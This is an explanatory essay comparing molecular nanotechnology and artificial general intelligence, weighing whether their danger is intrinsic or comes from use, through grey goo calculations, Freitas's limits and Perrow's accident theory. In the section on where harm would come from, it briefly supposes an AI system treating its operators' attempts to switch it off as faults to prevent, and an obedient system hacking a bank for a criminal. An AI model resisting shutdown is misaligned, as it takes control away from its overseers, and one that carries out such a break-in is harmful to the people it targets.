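# Is the danger in the technology or in its use? Molecular nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence compared

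## The two technologies and the question they raise

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building products in which machines place atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers on the future of technology have discussed the two together since the 1980s, because each could create great wealth and, on some accounts, lead to catastrophe.

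People who take the risk of catastrophe seriously disagree about its source. Some think a technology can go wrong by itself, whatever its makers intend, while others think it does harm only through what people do with it. Most of the argument over precautions depends on which view is right, and the answer may differ between molecular nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence.

### Molecular nanotechnology

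The engineer K. Eric Drexler first set out the idea of molecular nanotechnology in a 1981 scientific article. Chemists were then learning to design proteins, and Drexler expected this skill to lead to molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the proposal to a wide audience.

*Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), an electronic edition of the book, opens by contrasting two styles of technology. From flint axes to silicon chips, people have made things by chipping, cooking or spraying matter, which moves vast numbers of atoms at once. Drexler calls this "bulk technology" and proposes a "molecular technology" that would handle atoms and molecules one by one. As evidence that this could work, he points to ribosomes, the molecular machines in every living cell that build proteins by joining smaller molecules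 in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Programmable machines of molecular size therefore already exist. He argues that engineers could design new protein machines and use them to build tougher ones out of metal, ceramic or diamond, which would not fail when dried, chilled or heated.

Some of these tougher machines would be assemblers, programmed machines of molecular size that would bond atoms together, a few at a time, in almost any stable pattern. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce Drexler's picture of one. A box supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape whose pattern determines where the arm moves and which chemical tool it carries. Conveyors bring in molecules, the arm moves each one against the unfinished product, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler estimated that the whole device would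 contain about a million atoms and could place a million atoms a second, roughly as fast as the fastest enzymes work.

A machine that can build almost anything can presumably build another of its kind. Machines or organisms that copy themselves, such as bacteria, are called replicators. To replicate, an assembler would also need materials, energy, instructions and the machinery to process them. Drexler added up the parts of a complete system, including several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, and got less than 150 million atoms. He assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium takes in good conditions. These numbers are design estimates for a machine that nobody has built, but they are why early readers of the book worried about grey goo,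 the scenario in which replicators spread out of control and consume the living world.

Drexler later moved away from tiny replicators as a way of making things. From his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) onwards, the proposal centred on the nanofactory, a desktop-sized or larger machine that makes products by molecular nanotechnology and cannot copy itself unaided in the open. Inside it, rows of tiny devices would join molecules into small blocks, and larger devices would join those into bigger blocks until the product was finished. The devices would be fixed in place. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the organisation that Drexler co-founded to promote the field, a device pulled out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

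Supporters expect this machine to make goods cheaply and quickly. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* puts the cost of its products near that of raw materials and energy, at tens of cents per kilogram, excluding design, patents and regulation. The products could include another nanofactory, so the proposal still involves copying, but an owner must now supply the feedstock, power and design. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by an American charity evaluator, cites Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* that the machine could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and double productive capacity in the same time. GiveWell's term, "atomically precise manufacturing", is the name many later authors prefer for the nanofactory version of the idea. Drexler told GiveWell that this version does not include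 a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

None of this resembles the nanotechnology that companies sell today. The US government's research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, defines the word broadly, as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The definition takes in nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. A nanotube is a product with useful properties, whereas a nanofactory would be a means of production: as GiveWell notes, nanomaterials do not allow anyone to manufacture large objects to a program. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, use a scale of four levels to keep the meanings apart:

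- Level 1 covers chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, the etching of very small patterns and biotechnology.
- Level 2 covers large molecules that assemble themselves with atomic precision, and the mechanical manipulation of atoms.
- Level 3 covers the first productive systems of molecular machines, whether they imitate biology or not.
- Level 4 is atomically precise manufacturing at high speed and volume, which is where the nanofactory belongs.

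Peterson and colleagues expect the more substantial risks only at Level 4, so the safety of nanotubes is a separate matter, though a fair subject for regulators.

No nanofactory exists, and *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) acknowledges that the technology may not be feasible. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether it is.

Laboratories have nonetheless begun to place atoms mechanically, on a very small scale. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, built small carbon patterns on silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images surfaces atom by atom. They stood "tool" molecules upright on a surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine, and held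 a flat silicon chip above them. They removed hydrogen from the chosen spot on the chip to leave two reactive sites. They then removed the iodine from one tool, brought the chip and tool together in steps of 50 picometres (less than half the length of the carbon pair) until a bond formed, and drew them apart, leaving the pair on the chip. Nine rounds of this, at four degrees above absolute zero, produced an X of 18 carbon atoms. Single placements succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts.

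Their colleagues at the company, Blue, Morin and others (2026), removed silicon atoms instead. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports that a tool molecule designed for the purpose removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and that the team used it to cut a pattern of about ten atoms. Both papers are a company's reports on its own work, and Freitas and Merkle, long-standing advocates of the nanofactory, co-wrote both. Even taken at face value, the results are far from a factory. Cowie and colleagues stopped to take a new image after every 50-picometre step, while Drexler's assembler would place a million atoms each second.

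### Artificial general intelligence

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, presented a paper on future weapons to a conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) named assembler-based nanotechnology and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as the two developments that military planners had failed to take into account. *The AGI Revolution*, an article on the cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber, credits Gubrud with coining the phrase. He was concerned about war, since either technology could automate the production of arms and he expected rivals of roughly equal strength to race for the advantage.

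Peterson and colleagues reserve the term AGI for AI that exceeds people in all intellectual tasks, and note that others use it for AI that only equals a person. They add that many expect AI to progress quickly from equaling people to exceeding them. If so, the choice of definition matters less, at least for the question of danger.

People already use a less general kind of system, the AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, choosing its next action as it goes and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In late 2026, agents write and test software, search for information and operate other programs, often without a person approving each step. People disagree about whether the best of them count as AGI. Their existence makes the evidence on the two technologies uneven. Researchers can test some claims about AI on running systems, but claims about nanofactories have to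 rest on calculations, analogies with living cells and experiments with a handful of atoms.

Discussing the two technologies together makes practical sense. Foresight Institute expects each to speed up the other. Machine intelligence would design products for nanofactories thousands of times faster than human engineers could, and nanofactories would make computers far cheaper and more powerful. The fields also have similar histories. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* describes how both began with a clear and ambitious vision, attracted funding, and then filled with researchers whose shorter-term goals did little to advance that vision.

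The same post also points to a difference between the two technologies. Critics of new technology say that giving people such power is like giving loaded guns to children, and the post's author grants that there is some truth in this for nanotechnology, as for nuclear power. With AI, the author suggests, people could give the children an adult instead, if they build the AI right. Like an adult, such an AI could refuse a bad order, but it would also have purposes, which might not be the ones people would have chosen.

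### Where the harm would come from

A laboratory might build a replicator that can live on materials found outdoors, and the replicator might accidentally escape. Alternatively, a general might order a new weapon from a nanofactory and use it on a neighbouring country. In that case, the factory would have worked as its designers planned.

The same contrast applies to AI. Operators might instruct an AI system to keep a computer network running, and the system might come to treat their attempts to switch it off as faults to prevent, an aim they never meant to give it. Or a criminal might tell an obedient system to break into a bank's computers, and the system would do so. The escaped replicator and the AI managing the network do harm although everyone involved meant well, while the general and the criminal get what they asked for.

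The distinction determines which precautions are worth taking. A danger is intrinsic if it remains even when all the builders and users mean well and take ordinary care. In that case, a government could license every laboratory and vet every operator, and the replicator might still escape. The remedy then has to be a change to the machine itself or a decision not to build it.

If the danger comes from use, a safer design may not help. A nanofactory that cannot copy itself in the open will still make weapons for a general, and an AI system that does precisely what its user wants will do so for a criminal too. Precautions would have to address who has access to the technology, what the law forbids, and what rival states can agree on and verify. These measures can do harm themselves. Peterson and colleagues think that detecting hostile work on nanotechnology would take about as much monitoring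 as detecting hostile biotechnology, a level they compare to a pervasive surveillance state. A society that misjudged the source of the danger could accept such surveillance and remain exposed to an accident, or spend years making a machine accident-proof and then lose a war in which it was used as a weapon.

Design and use are not always easy to separate. Drexler suggested to GiveWell that manufacturers could build nanofactories able to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This design would restrict what owners could do with the machine, and the safeguard would work only as long as nobody built an unrestricted model.

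Harm could come about by four routes, and a single disaster might involve more than one of them, as when a general orders a weapon that then copies itself beyond his control. The routes are:

- runaway copying, in which a replicator makes copies that make further copies faster than anyone can stop them;
- human use, whether in war, in crime or through recklessness;
- a machine's own aims, where an AI system pursues something that its makers and users did not intend; and
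- a hidden defect, a flaw that sits in many systems at once until some event sets it off, as many people feared of the Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K).

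## What it means for danger to lie in a technology

All four routes face the objection that only people are to blame, never machines. Its well-known slogan is "Guns don't kill, people kill", which the National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, printed on a bumper sticker in the 1970s. If the objection holds for every technology, no replicator or AI system can be dangerous in itself, and all precautions should aim at people.

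### The neutrality thesis

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, defends the view behind the slogan in his title. He calls it the value neutrality thesis, which holds that technological artefacts do not contain values. Philosophers seldom argue for this outright. Heyndels names Pitt as a clear exception, and Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call his the best defence of the thesis, although they reject it.

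Another opponent, Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the core of the argument. With Pitt's definition of a value put first, it runs:

1. A value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and it moves that person to act.
2. An artefact contains values in more than a figurative sense only if people can find them there by observation.
3. People cannot find them there. On the drawing of a bridge they see one figure for its height and another for the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks either figure as somebody's value.
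4. Anyone who still insists that artefacts contain values must admit that they contain a great many, because designers, managers and marketers all make decisions and every decision involves values. Nobody could single out the ones that count.

Pitt concludes that artefacts contain either no values or so many that saying they contain values is trivial. His example is the F-16 fighter, which can delight a football crowd with a fly-past or kill people, depending on what its operators decide.

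Pitt also suspects that people who disagree with him blame machines to escape responsibility. If a driver brakes for a child in the road and the brakes fail, he says, either the driver neglected the maintenance or someone made, fitted or inspected the brakes badly, so a person is always at fault. This assumes that every mechanical failure results from someone's carelessness, which researchers who study industrial accidents have disputed.

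### What designers build in

The best-known counterexample comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses ordered them low to block twelve-foot buses and so keep the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on buses from reaching the public beach. Historians have since disputed the story, so it is weak evidence.

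Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful, because nobody suspects that the harm it did was planned. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but the machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The growers who bought the machine used it as its makers intended. The losses came from the machine's size and price, and from a research system that had long favoured large farms.

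In both cases engineers could have built something different, but Winner thinks that other technologies require a particular political arrangement or at least strongly favour one. Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim when they say that small, scattered panels suit local democracy. His example of the stronger claim is the atom bomb, which any state that owns one, whatever its form of government, has to keep under a rigid chain of command. He applies similar reasoning to plutonium, which power companies might recycle as reactor fuel. Because thieves could steal it, the authorities would have grounds to vet workers, tap telephones and watch ordinary citizens. These measures would reduce everyone's freedom even if officials only wanted to keep people safe. The surveillance that Peterson and colleagues expect nanotechnology to require would come about in the same way.

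A design can also favour one purpose, according to the Dutch philosophers Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel. Their *Can technology embody values?* (2014) distinguishes the value that designers intend, the value that the finished thing embodies and the value that people realise when they use it. Miller quotes their main example, the sea dike. A dike's function, keeping out the sea, is hardly distinguishable from the safety that people want from it, whereas a knife's function, cutting, is separate from the good or bad end that somebody cuts for.

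Miller then attacks Pitt's argument. He thinks its definition of a value begs the question, since bridges obviously have no motives, and he prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He also denies that values must be visible to be present. For example, many people never notice that the bars dividing a city bench into seats also stop homeless people from sleeping on it, though he adds that an observer who looks for reasons can usually find the value. He holds that an artefact embodies a value when a value-laden function needs certain physical features and nothing else reasonably explains why they are there. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps meet this condition because they had extra chambers for speed and, unlike ordinary crematoria, no way to keep each person's ashes separate.

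Miller replies to the charge of triviality by arguing that built things last. A city can repeal a rule in an afternoon, but making the old stations of the New York subway accessible to disabled people would mean digging up much of the system again. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

These replies refute the thesis as Pitt states it, at least for things built to do one job. They are much weaker for machines with many uses, because Miller's principle applies only where nothing else explains the design. A nanofactory that could make both surgical instruments and rifles would have few features that only rifle-making explains, and the same is true of an AI system that can write any kind of program. Values are also a poor guide to danger. A reactor can be dangerous even if its engineers wanted only cheap electricity,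 and an avalanche can kill people although it has no values.

### Von Neumann's neutral but dangerous technology

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in a June 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine that technology was both neutral and dangerous by nature.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued that the trouble was that the world had run out of room. Since the eighteenth century, each advance in energy, control and communication had let people act faster. Human reactions and habits set the pace of most activities, so people seldom used the speed to finish sooner and instead did larger things in the same time, over larger areas. This expansion absorbed the political strains as long as there was new territory. By the 1950s, the area that one action could affect was approaching the size of the Earth.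 In war, a minor invention could now be decisive before the other side could respond. Existing nations would soon be as vulnerable as Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

He expected the next decades to bring very cheap nuclear energy, more automation, better communications and control of the climate, which interested him most. He noted that industry's carbon dioxide might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought people could also change the climate on purpose, for example by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice field so that the ice absorbed more sunlight and melted. This would cost about as much as building a railway system. The knowledge needed to improve a climate could also be used to wreck an enemy's.

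From this he drew two conclusions that look contradictory. He called technology "neutral all through", since it provides means of control that can serve any purpose, but he also wrote of technological power, "Its danger is intrinsic." He meant that the danger comes from techniques that are useful, or closely related to useful ones, rather than from some particularly destructive invention. The more useful these techniques are, the more they can upset the balance between nations.

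He therefore thought that banning the bad techniques and keeping the good ones would not work, since "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". The sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, stopping any one branch would require ending all technical progress. Governments had already tried to separate military research from the rest, but their secrets lasted perhaps five years, and a ban would have to be permanent. Whoever broke the ban would also gain, because useful and harmful work are so closely related. Enforcement would therefore have to be worldwide, and a world authority strong enough to do it could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept such a restraint before the disasters it feared had happened.

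He thought an end to war would be a better solution, but he doubted that the revulsion against war would last. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require people to be patient, flexible and intelligent.

Some of von Neumann's forecasts failed: energy did not become nearly free, and no government controls the climate. His argument about lions and lambs does not depend on those forecasts, but it has two limits. First, it concerns techniques and knowledge, so it leaves room for bans on finished objects. A state can forbid the death-camp furnace without forbidding the study of combustion. Second, it gives little weight to delay. He conceded that a few years' lead can matter in military secrecy, and it could matter as much to people who need time to prepare a defence.

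He also uses "intrinsic" more loosely than the sense in which a danger remains even when users are benign and careful. Most of the danger he described would disappear if no government were willing to make war, which is why he placed the abolition of war above any ban. Some would remain in climate control, where a well-meant change in the Arctic might improve the weather in one country and ruin harvests in another.

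### Accidents that nobody intends

Von Neumann said that the crisis he described did not arise from accidents or human error. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, by contrast, studied accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where half a reactor core melted in March 1979.

That accident began with a minor fault in the plant's water system. A relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water drained through the open valve. Because another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each step was reasonable given that they could see only the instruments.

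Perrow traced such events to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow at the time. The other is tight coupling, where one step leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. A university is complex, but its parts are loosely connected, so a failure in one department seldom spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that a serious accident there is bound to happen eventually. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's own properties, even if they are rare.

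Adding safety devices helps less than one might expect, because each device is another part that can interact with the others. Complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need operators who strictly follow a plan, and no organisation can fully provide both. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and should tolerate less catastrophic systems while improving them. If he is right, Pitt's account of the failed brakes leaves out an important kind of case, where everyone did a reasonable job and the harm came from how the parts interacted.

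The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases dates from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

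In another case, a safeguard added to the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

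Sagan had expected the record to favour the optimists, but concluded that it supported Perrow. The optimists were Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others in Berkeley, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They had watched air traffic controllers, electricity grid operators and aircraft carrier crews, who ran complex and tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers normally give orders down a strict hierarchy. When flying becomes intense, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt a landing. The crews train constantly and report their own mistakes. Carrier operations are evidence against Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine central control with local judgement.

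La Porte objected that Sagan had turned these observations into a rival theory that the group never held. Its members had described how some organisations stay safe, without promising that others could copy them or that the safety would last. The two sides are hard to test against each other, because a decade without disaster may mean that the organisation is reliable or that its accident has not happened yet. Carrier crews also land aircraft thousands of times a year and can learn from small errors, an advantage that Sagan's commanders lacked because they could not practise a nuclear war.

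### Four claims in one phrase

People who call a technology "intrinsically dangerous" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others:

- **It is unstable by itself.** The system leaves its safe state unless something actively holds it there. Nitroglycerine, which can explode when somebody drops it, is close to this condition.
- **It is prone to accidents.** Small faults combine into large failures, as Perrow described, even if every part would sit quietly when left alone. The American warning network of 1962 was of this kind.
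- **It is destabilising between rivals.** States that own it, or fear that others will, have reason to race or strike first although none of them wants war. Von Neumann was mostly concerned with this.
- **It is easy to misuse.** People with little money or skill can do serious harm with it, as they can with a gun.

Making a technology less prone to accidents can also make it easier to misuse. In the 1860s Alfred Nobel mixed nitroglycerine with a porous earth to make dynamite, which workers could carry and drop without an explosion. This was an early example of inherently safe design, because it removed much of the hazard from the material itself. It also gave bombers an explosive they could carry through the streets, and by the 1880s they were doing so in several European cities.

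### A test with benign users

A two-step test helps tell these claims apart. The first step is to assume that everyone who builds and uses the technology means well and takes ordinary care. Any serious harm that still follows is intrinsic to the technology. The second step is to keep the technology the same and change the users from careful to reckless to hostile. If the harm grows a great deal, much of the danger comes from use.

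Instability and proneness to accidents show up in the first step, and ease of misuse shows up in the second. Rivalry between states does not fit neatly into either, because two peaceful governments can still arm against each other if neither can be sure of the other.

If only careful and well-meaning people had guns, deliberate shootings would nearly stop, though occasional accidents would remain. If robbers had the same guns, many more people would die. But a gun may also change the person who carries it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, argues that holding a gun turns a person into a potential gunman. *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* builds a general account on a similar idea, that artefacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. Miller carried a rifle for about three years of military service and felt as if he were carrying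 a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. If Canada's experience is common, we cannot assume that people who are given guns will stay as benign as they were.

A reactor without active cooling is nearly the opposite case. The fuel in a large reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the full-power rate. In most designs pumps must carry this heat away, and if they stop for long enough the fuel melts, whatever the crew wants. The danger is intrinsic to the design, not to nuclear power as such. In April 1986 engineers in Idaho switched off the main pumps of a small experimental reactor, EBR-II, while it was running at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor's materials expanded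 as they warmed, which made the nuclear reaction die down, and nothing was damaged.

The result of this test depends on how much care counts as ordinary. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the cooling failed and three cores melted. If ordinary care means what most operators did at the time, the disaster is evidence that the danger lies in the reactors. But a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made, because it judged that the operator and its regulators should have foreseen the risk. A technology that is safe only when run with the care of an aircraft carrier's crew may fail the test.

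The hardest of the three cases is a vial of smallpox virus. It does nothing in a locked freezer, so it is not unstable by itself. Careful scientists could keep it for decades while a terrorist could start an epidemic with it, which suggests a danger from use, but even careful people make mistakes. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. Investigators blamed poor laboratory practice, although how the virus reached her is still disputed.

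The danger of the vial also depends on how many people are immune, which neither step of the test varies. In 1950 many people were vaccinated. Most countries ended routine vaccination by about 1980, after the disease had been eradicated, so the same vial is now far more dangerous, although neither the virus nor its keepers have changed. Some researchers make a similar argument about AI when they deny that safety is a property of a model. With smallpox, good intentions matter mainly before a release. Afterwards the virus copies itself, and the number of deaths depends much more on how fast it spreads than on whether a technician or a terrorist released it.

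## Runaway copying: the case for intrinsic danger in nanotechnology

The best-known argument that nanotechnology is dangerous in itself is Drexler's warning about replicators in *Engines of Creation*. If they could live on any plant or animal, they might spread until nothing living was left, whether or not anyone had meant to release them. The smallpox virus, by contrast, infects only people in nature, so vaccinating enough of them stops it.

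### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler's replicator, with its billion atoms, would copy itself in a thousand seconds. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he imagines one floating in a bottle of chemicals. Each copy would also start copying itself, so the number of machines would double every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines, whereas the original working alone would have made only 36 copies.

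They would still be hard to find. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so 69 billion replicators of that size would weigh little more than a milligram. After another 30 doublings, a little over 18 hours from the start, they would weigh more than a tonne. Drexler calculated that with unlimited chemicals they would outweigh the Earth within two days, though in practice the chemicals would run out first. Most of the growth comes at the end. Once the replicators had used a thousandth of the chemicals, they would use up the rest in ten more doublings, or less than three hours at this speed.

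The threat depends on what replicators could consume outside a closed container. Drexler thought artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that animals would be unable to eat the artificial ones. He also thought tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria could spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days.

Evolution makes small changes to whatever already works, so it has never tried most of the materials and mechanisms that an engineer could choose. This is why aircraft can fly faster than any bird. But no aircraft can live on seeds and lay eggs, and a replicator in the wild would have to do the equivalent while competing with bacteria that have had billions of years to adapt. Engineers might eventually build such a replicator, but their early attempts would probably not survive in the wild.

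Drexler concluded, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident. If so, the danger is intrinsic, because well-meaning people taking ordinary care could still cause the catastrophe.

### What would slow the copying

Within weeks of Joy's essay, Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex in Texas, tried to put numbers on the threat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, started with the case in which nothing gets in the replicators' way. He estimated that the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. The time to consume the living world is then

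t = τ × ln(M/m),

where τ is the copying time, m is the mass of the first machine (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms) and M is the mass of all the replicators that the world's living matter could supply with carbon (1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms). The logarithm comes to about 76, so the process would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. The size of the living world hardly matters to this result, because halving it removes only one doubling.

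Freitas then looked for limits on copying, beginning with the supply of materials and energy. Replicators made mostly of carbon would find little carbon and almost no energy in rock. Living matter supplies both, so it would be the target. But it does not supply every element in the right proportion. The machine designs that Freitas examined contain up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, against 0.2 per cent in the human body, and this shortage could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. A designer could reduce the delay by choosing other materials.

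Distance also limits how fast replicators could spread. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to reach the whole Earth from one place. This would slow an accident at a single laboratory far more than an attack. Freitas estimates that releasing replicators at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut the month to six hours.

Freitas put most weight on waste heat. Breaking and making strong chemical bonds gives off heat, which Drexler had estimated at about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product with ordinary methods. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster when it is warmer. Freitas divided the heat from the last round of copying, in which the replicators double from half the living world to all of it, by the extra heat that the Earth could radiate at a given temperature:

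t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

Here E is the heat in joules, T is the surface temperature in kelvins and the last number is the power of incoming sunlight in watts. Without replicators, the temperature in this simple model is 281 kelvins, or about 8°C. The next table gives the shortest time for the last round at three higher temperatures. It includes the very efficient methods Drexler thought possible in theory, which would give off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram.

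| Surface temperature | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees of warming) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas knew of no design that could work at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and he expected that replicators able to digest every kind of living matter would be wasteful, so he took the left-hand column as the realistic one. Replicators with no other limits would have to take about 20 months to consume the world's living matter, or heat the planet so much that everyone noticed. Slower ones might escape notice for longer, but they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year just to outpace regrowth.

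If the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and the planet warms to 300 kelvins, heat begins to slow them only when they together weigh about 50 million tonnes. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas wanted satellites to be watching for hot spots long before that.

Readers of Freitas's paper raised objections within days. On an internet mailing list, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but had several concerns. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, pointed out that replicators need not convert living matter to kill it. They could turn a tenth of it into copies, cut up the rest and store it for later. This would give off about a tenth of the heat, so the destruction could go roughly ten times as fast. McCluskey also suggested that replicators might carry heat from the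 front, where they were feeding, to areas they had already stripped.

Freitas also seems to have overestimated the heat. He assumed 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total, although by his own estimate burning all of it would release only about 10²³. Apart from sunlight, which the formula already counts, replicators cannot give off more energy than their food contains. Using the smaller number cuts the 20 months to about four. Adding McCluskey's shortcut cuts them to less than two weeks, so the month that the wind needs would limit an outbreak from one laboratory more than the heat would.

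Some replicators might not need to eat living things. Freitas considered "grey dust", machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen that would float in the air, feed on carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Starting from one machine, and leaving aside the time needed to spread, they would dim the sun by 1 per cent in less than two days and block it completely about three and a half hours later. He thought sensitive dust monitors could detect them much earlier. As a defence, he proposed a fleet of robots, unable to copy themselves, that would carry an extremely fine net down through the whole atmosphere in about a day. A million sites would each need to launch 88 kilograms of these robots.

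A defence of this kind works only if people build it beforehand. McCluskey objected that early detection had not been enough to stop AIDS, wildfires or invasions, and saw no reason to be sure that defensive technology would improve faster than attackers' technology. Joy went further and said that a shield of nanomachines looked so dangerous that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas's limits make the two-hour catastrophe very unlikely, but they don't rule out one that takes weeks or months, and the warning time they give helps only people who have prepared.

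### Why a nanofactory needs no replicator

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the American advocacy group Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe exponential manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They did not dispute the arithmetic of doubling, but argued that manufacturers could have the benefits of doubling without releasing, or even building, a machine that could copy itself in the wild.

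In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman proposed that people could build and run machines at the scale of nanometres. Such precision would make it easy to produce many identical machines, including machines for making more machines. A manufacturer could therefore double its capacity again and again, a process called "exponential manufacturing". The early proposals relied on tiny replicators to do this, which led to the fear of runaway copying.

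But a factory can double its capacity without resembling an organism, since it only has to make the parts of another factory. Drexler's 1992 design, which Freitas and Merkle describe, has ten stages of progressively larger machines, none of which has to find its own fuel and raw materials or leave the factory.

Phoenix and Drexler concluded that productive nanomachinery need not be able to move about, use natural resources or change by small mutations. Giving it these abilities would take extra engineering and make it worse at its job. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) regretted not describing a desktop factory sooner, because people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer, instead of swarms of tiny bugs.

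This is also why the pair thought that runaway copying could not happen by accident. A worn gear or a programming error might make a nanofactory produce scrap or the wrong product, but it would not give a stationary machine the ability to travel and digest wood. Somebody would have to deliberately design these abilities, test them and make them work together, even though simpler machines would do any commercial job better.

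Phoenix and Drexler accepted that building a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine was physically possible, but they thought it would be very difficult and that few people would have reason to try. They thought weapons that do not replicate would be easier to build and attract more investment. They therefore ranked deliberate abuse, especially in military competition, above accidents as a risk. They also wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling such a machine.

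### Five capabilities

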